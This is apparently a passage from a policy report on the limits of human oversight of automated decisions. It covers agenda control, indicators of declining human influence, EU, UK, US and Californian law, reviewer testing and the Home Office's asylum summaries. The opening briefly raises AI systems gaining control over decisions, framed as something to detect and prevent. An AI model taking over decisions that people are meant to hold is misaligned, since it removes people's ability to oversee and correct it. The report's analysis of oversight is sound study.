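An AI system can also gain influence without having a vote. If all five board members are people but a system picks 10 of 200 applications for them to consider, the board can't fund any of the other 190, even if its members all agree. Moon and Boudreaux call this "agenda control", and someone who only counted votes would miss it. In the final state of their model, a single minimal coalition can settle every choice. That coalition could consist of AI systems, or of one leader whose software follows their instructions, so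 the same measures could detect a loss of control to either.

The forum post *I started with a workplace question* likewise calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep. The evidence that matters depends on the premise:

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Agencies that automate become slower to correct mistakes than similar agencies that don't | No difference appears after several years |
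| AI takes over the work of deciding | Staff spend less time on each file and catch fewer planted errors | Staff catch as many planted errors as AI use grows |
| Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it | Organisations drop checks that the public needs, and lose nothing by it | Lawsuits, regulators or lost customers make them restore the checks |
| Going back gets harder | Agencies keep faulty tools because too few staff can work without them | Agencies drop tools after years of use and soon work as well as before |
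| People's influence declines | Elected governments order changes that automated offices can't or don't carry out | Governments change automated policies as easily as they changed manual ones |

Override rates are missing from the table because a low rate can mean either a good system or a careless reviewer.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An agency could test this by switching a tool off in one office for two weeks a year and comparing that office's speed and accuracy with other offices'. Some slowdown would be expected, since the tool was supposed to save time. But if staff could no longer reach sound decisions, the agency would need to retrain them while it still employed people who could teach the work.

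## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Lawmakers have mostly tried to keep people in control of automated decisions by requiring a person to take part, but have seldom required organisations to show that this person can spot mistakes. An organisation can be fined for leaving the person out, but often faces no additional penalty if its reviewer misses an error.

The agency in the earlier example bears £100 of the cost of each error, and its system errs in 10 per cent of cases. A careful review of a case costs the agency £20 and saves it £5.10 on average. Suppose a glance at the output costs £1, catches 5 per cent of errors and satisfies the law. The glance saves the agency only 50p on average, but the agency will pay for it because it is the cheapest way to comply. To change that, a law has to require more than a glance or make errors more expensive for the agency.

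Policymakers have tried several approaches, set out in two EU rules, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a memorandum from the US budget office and a Californian law on health insurance.

| Rule | Who must comply | Steps of the ladder it mainly governs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people, and some that score them | 5, and 3 if others rely heavily on a score | In force since 2018 |
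| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | 3 to 5 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Act, section 80 | Organisations that decide about people | 5, and 3 or 4 if the review is not meaningful | Fully in force since February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Any step that supplies a main basis for the decision | In force, with safeguards due by April 2026 |
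| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Health insurers | 4 and 5, when care is refused, delayed or changed | In force since January 2025 |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or a decision that is necessary for a contract. Under those two exceptions, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

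A German case made it harder for companies to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each output, which would seem to make the decision no longer "solely" automated. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

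In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have to. The judges wanted to close that gap. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority but most of the real authority lay in the score, and the Court attached the legal duties to the score. The judgment also gave SCHUFA a reason to get its customers to consider other evidence, because an agency now carries a legal risk of its own if its customers follow its scores automatically.

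The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the law to apply. The share of scores a lender follows is a poor measure of reliance, for the same reason that override rates are. A judge would learn more from what else the staff looked at and how long they took to decide.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the change. Article 22 still applies in its original form.

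### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns design. The maker of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

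The awareness requirement is probably the weakest, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The design duty is more promising because it falls on the company that can most easily make errors visible. A maker bound by Article 14 would find it harder to defend leaving references out of its summaries, as the designers of the Home Office's pilot did.

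The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities examine asylum applications. But a listed system can be exempt from the duty if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The maker is the first to assess whether a system qualifies for this exemption. A company selling a summarisation tool could argue that summarising is only preparatory, even if some officials read only the summaries.

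These requirements do not bind anyone yet. Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), EU lawmakers separated the AI Act amendments from a wider reform of data law so they could extend this deadline in time. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Makers now have until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

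The delay also postpones Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, as well as the design duty.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An organisation can now make most significant decisions without human involvement, but it must tell the people affected and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions.

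These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process scored them low. The manager is meaningfully involved in the first decision but may not be in the second. On this reading, the £1 glance would not count as meaningful involvement.

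*Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, an innovation body for London's councils, points out that data protection law may require human review, which also helps determine whether a decision is solely automated. This gives employers an odd incentive to add a competent reviewer, because they then escape the special safeguards for automated decisions, and the rejected candidate loses the rights attached to them. That is a fair exchange if the reviewer can correct mistakes, but otherwise the candidate gains very little in return.

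The ICO will have to enforce this distinction, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO published its detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft in March. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said the final version was expected later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice.

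Ministers can also declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. They could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to allow it. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for such regulations. The Act already sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision does not count if an officer could have intervened, even if officers never do.

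### American rules for agencies and insurers

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It classes a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a person reviews the output, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having someone sign off on the decision, as a British agency might.

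Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using systems that don't meet these requirements. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations, and an agency that has lost its reviewers to staff cuts might ask for such a waiver. The agency also first judges whether its own system is high-impact, and the consequences of a wrong judgement fall mostly on others.

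(Rudolf Rojas, who called constant human review "untenable", may not need a waiver. Agents that patch software at the Department of Agriculture could well fall outside the definition.)

California's law is narrower and stricter. When a health insurer considers whether treatment is medically necessary, AI may not refuse, delay or change the care. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that the treatment is unnecessary. The insurer must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Software can still approve a request by itself, which makes sense because a wrong approval is less likely to harm the patient than a wrong refusal.

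The rule makes refusals more expensive, but perhaps not by much. If a clinician costs $150 an hour and spends ten minutes on a case, each refusal costs the insurer $25. That would discourage it from refusing a $20 blood test but not a $2,000 scan. The clinician may also take much less than ten minutes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At $150 an hour, that is 5 cents a refusal. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine claims. The software was simple, but the case shows that legally requiring a doctor's decision does little unless someone checks how the doctor makes it.

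### Disclosure terms in consultancy contracts

These laws mostly do not cover a consultant's report, even if a chatbot wrote all of it, because the report does not decide an individual's case. Governments have to rely on contracts instead. Since 2024, British procurement guidance has included optional questions that departments can ask bidders about whether they used AI to write their bids or will use it to do the work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that a department can use to control a supplier's use of AI. The questions and clauses both predate the scandal over Deloitte's report on benefit penalties, and they help only if the department uses them. In November 2025, a month after the corrected report appeared, Australia published a plan for AI in its public service, promising clearer expectations for consultants and other outside providers.

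A single declaration at the start of a project would not have prevented Deloitte's mistakes, because the false references came from AI use later on. A useful clause would require the firm to disclose AI use task by task, up to final delivery. Even that clause could stop being useful if every supplier declared AI use for everything, since officials would no longer know which pages to check.

Disclosure also doesn't change how much the firm could lose unless the contract attaches a penalty. In the earlier calculation, a firm that stood to lose only its last instalment would skip checking its references if it thought the chance of exposure was below about 7 per cent. If the firm could lose its whole A$440,000 fee over invented sources, that threshold would fall to 1.6 per cent.

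### Green's case against oversight rules

All the laws above assume that a person can correct the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents and found that this assumption had hardly been tested. The policies took three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by software, letting officials overrule it, and requiring officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them.

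Green also argues that a faulty tool nobody would allow to decide alone becomes acceptable once an official is supposed to watch it. The agency gets a false sense of security, the vendor avoids scrutiny, and the low-ranking official takes the blame. Green concludes that an oversight rule can therefore be worse than useless, because it makes a bad system easier to adopt.

The trials of reviewers support the claim that human oversight is unreliable, though they also show that its quality depends on the task and on how people see the advice. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to prove, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rules. An agency with a large enough backlog might have bought the same tool and dropped the reviewer. In that case, the rule at least kept someone who could stop an obvious mistake.

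Green proposes a two-stage process as an alternative to banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would then have to publish the justification and obtain public review and approval before using the tool. M-25-21 covers part of the first stage by requiring agencies to test high-impact systems in advance, but it lets agencies approve their own systems.

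Green's plan would need to address the risk that staff may paste files into an unofficial chatbot while they wait for approval, as some asylum caseworkers already have. A short, supervised trial during the approval process might be safer than a long delay.

### How to prove that review works

An agency could test its reviewers before launch by planting errors in closed cases, where a missed error can't hurt anyone. The test has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50 to 69 per cent.

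The errors should also be rare enough that reviewers don't expect one in every file. If one file in ten contains an error, a test with 100 errors needs 1,000 files. Caseworkers with summaries spent 49 minutes on each asylum transcript. At that pace, and at the invented wage of £25 an hour used earlier, the test would cost about £20,000, which is a small sum for a national system.

Testing reviewers with planted errors also helps a regulator interpret the override rate. The two offices described earlier each overrode 10 outputs in 1,000. If reviewers in one office caught nearly all the planted errors and reviewers in the other caught 10 per cent, the first office's system probably made about 10 errors and the second's about 100. This assumes that the overrides were justified and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. A regulator should ask for both the override rate and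 the share of planted errors caught, but should not set a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by changing correct outputs.

Checking whether reviewers have enough time is easier still. Suppose ten reviewers each have six hours a day for review and together must clear 240 files a day, which gives them 15 minutes per file. If a proper reading takes 49 minutes, an inspector can tell without opening a file that the review can't be working. A legal duty to set aside the time would make $c$ unavoidable, so the organisation would gain nothing by hurrying reviewers. Reviewers could still leave a file open while doing something else, so the duty would work best alongside planted errors.

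### Whether the law reaches an asylum summary

The Home Office's summarisation tool tests the British rules well because it is on the second step of the ladder. It proposes no outcome, and an official signs every decision. In a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026, barristers note that the rules on automated decisions apply only where no person is meaningfully involved, and they base their case on other law. From what they understand of how officials use the tools, they accept that officials do not appear to be delegating their decisions, but add that this could change with practice.

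They are probably right that the automated-decision rules do not apply. A caseworker who has read only the summary must still judge whether the claimant is credible and at risk, which involves more than clicking on a low score. The SCHUFA judgment does little to change this, because British courts may consider it but are not bound by it, and a summary does not push the official towards one answer as a credit score does. A duty limited to solely automated decisions therefore does not cover a summary, even one that omits the crucial fact.

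The Home Office has a strong reason to keep its asylum decisions from counting as solely automated. Asylum interviews are full of sensitive data about religion, politics and sexuality, so solely automated decisions would generally require either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

The barristers' strongest argument is that officials must consider all the relevant evidence themselves, rather than leave that to an AI tool. If an official relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact, the decision may be unlawful even though a human made it. The barristers also argue that the Home Office had to investigate the tools' accuracy properly before adopting them, and that fairness requires it to tell claimants about the summary and show it to them. Inaccurate summaries may also breach data protection law. Because a wrong refusal can send someone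 back to torture, human rights law requires a rigorous assessment of each claim.

The barristers do not think using AI in asylum work is always unlawful. They see no problem under the evidence duty if an official reads the whole transcript as well as the summary. But like Illingworth, they doubt the tool would then save time, and they suspect officials will rely on summaries to a material extent. They suggest an index instead, which would list, for example, the paragraphs where a claimant describes torture. That would move the tool down to the first step of the ladder, and the official would go back to reading the claimant's own words.

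The government responds that AI does not make asylum decisions. Norris told Parliament in April that it provides "insightful information that can further inform choices". The opinion had criticised the apparent lack of clear guidance requiring officials to consider all the original material. A month later, Norris assured Parliament that they must read all of it. The government has moved less on transparency. It tells claimants nothing about its processes or tools, and Norris would not confirm that it would publish its data protection assessments. Open Rights Group has since obtained them only in redacted form.

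Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* reports that the Home Office has also confirmed that it did not follow the government's own AI Playbook, and that it referred to the pilots when explaining why. The pilots ended in December 2024, two months before the Playbook was published, so this is a reasonable explanation for them but not for the rollouts of 2025 and 2026.

No court has ruled on these arguments, and the opinion is advice to a campaign group. The government's position is sound under the automated-decision rules, but its soundness under the evidence duty depends on whether caseworkers read the transcripts. A claimant may not have to prove that they didn't. If a transcript mentions the police chief's cousin and the refusal letter doesn't, the claimant can challenge the omission without knowing that AI was involved.

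Such challenges could also make the errors expensive. The barristers cite a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If a summary saves £9.60, as in the earlier example, one extra appeal for about every 420 summaries would cancel the saving. But the asylum offices would bear that loss only if the appeals came out of their budgets.
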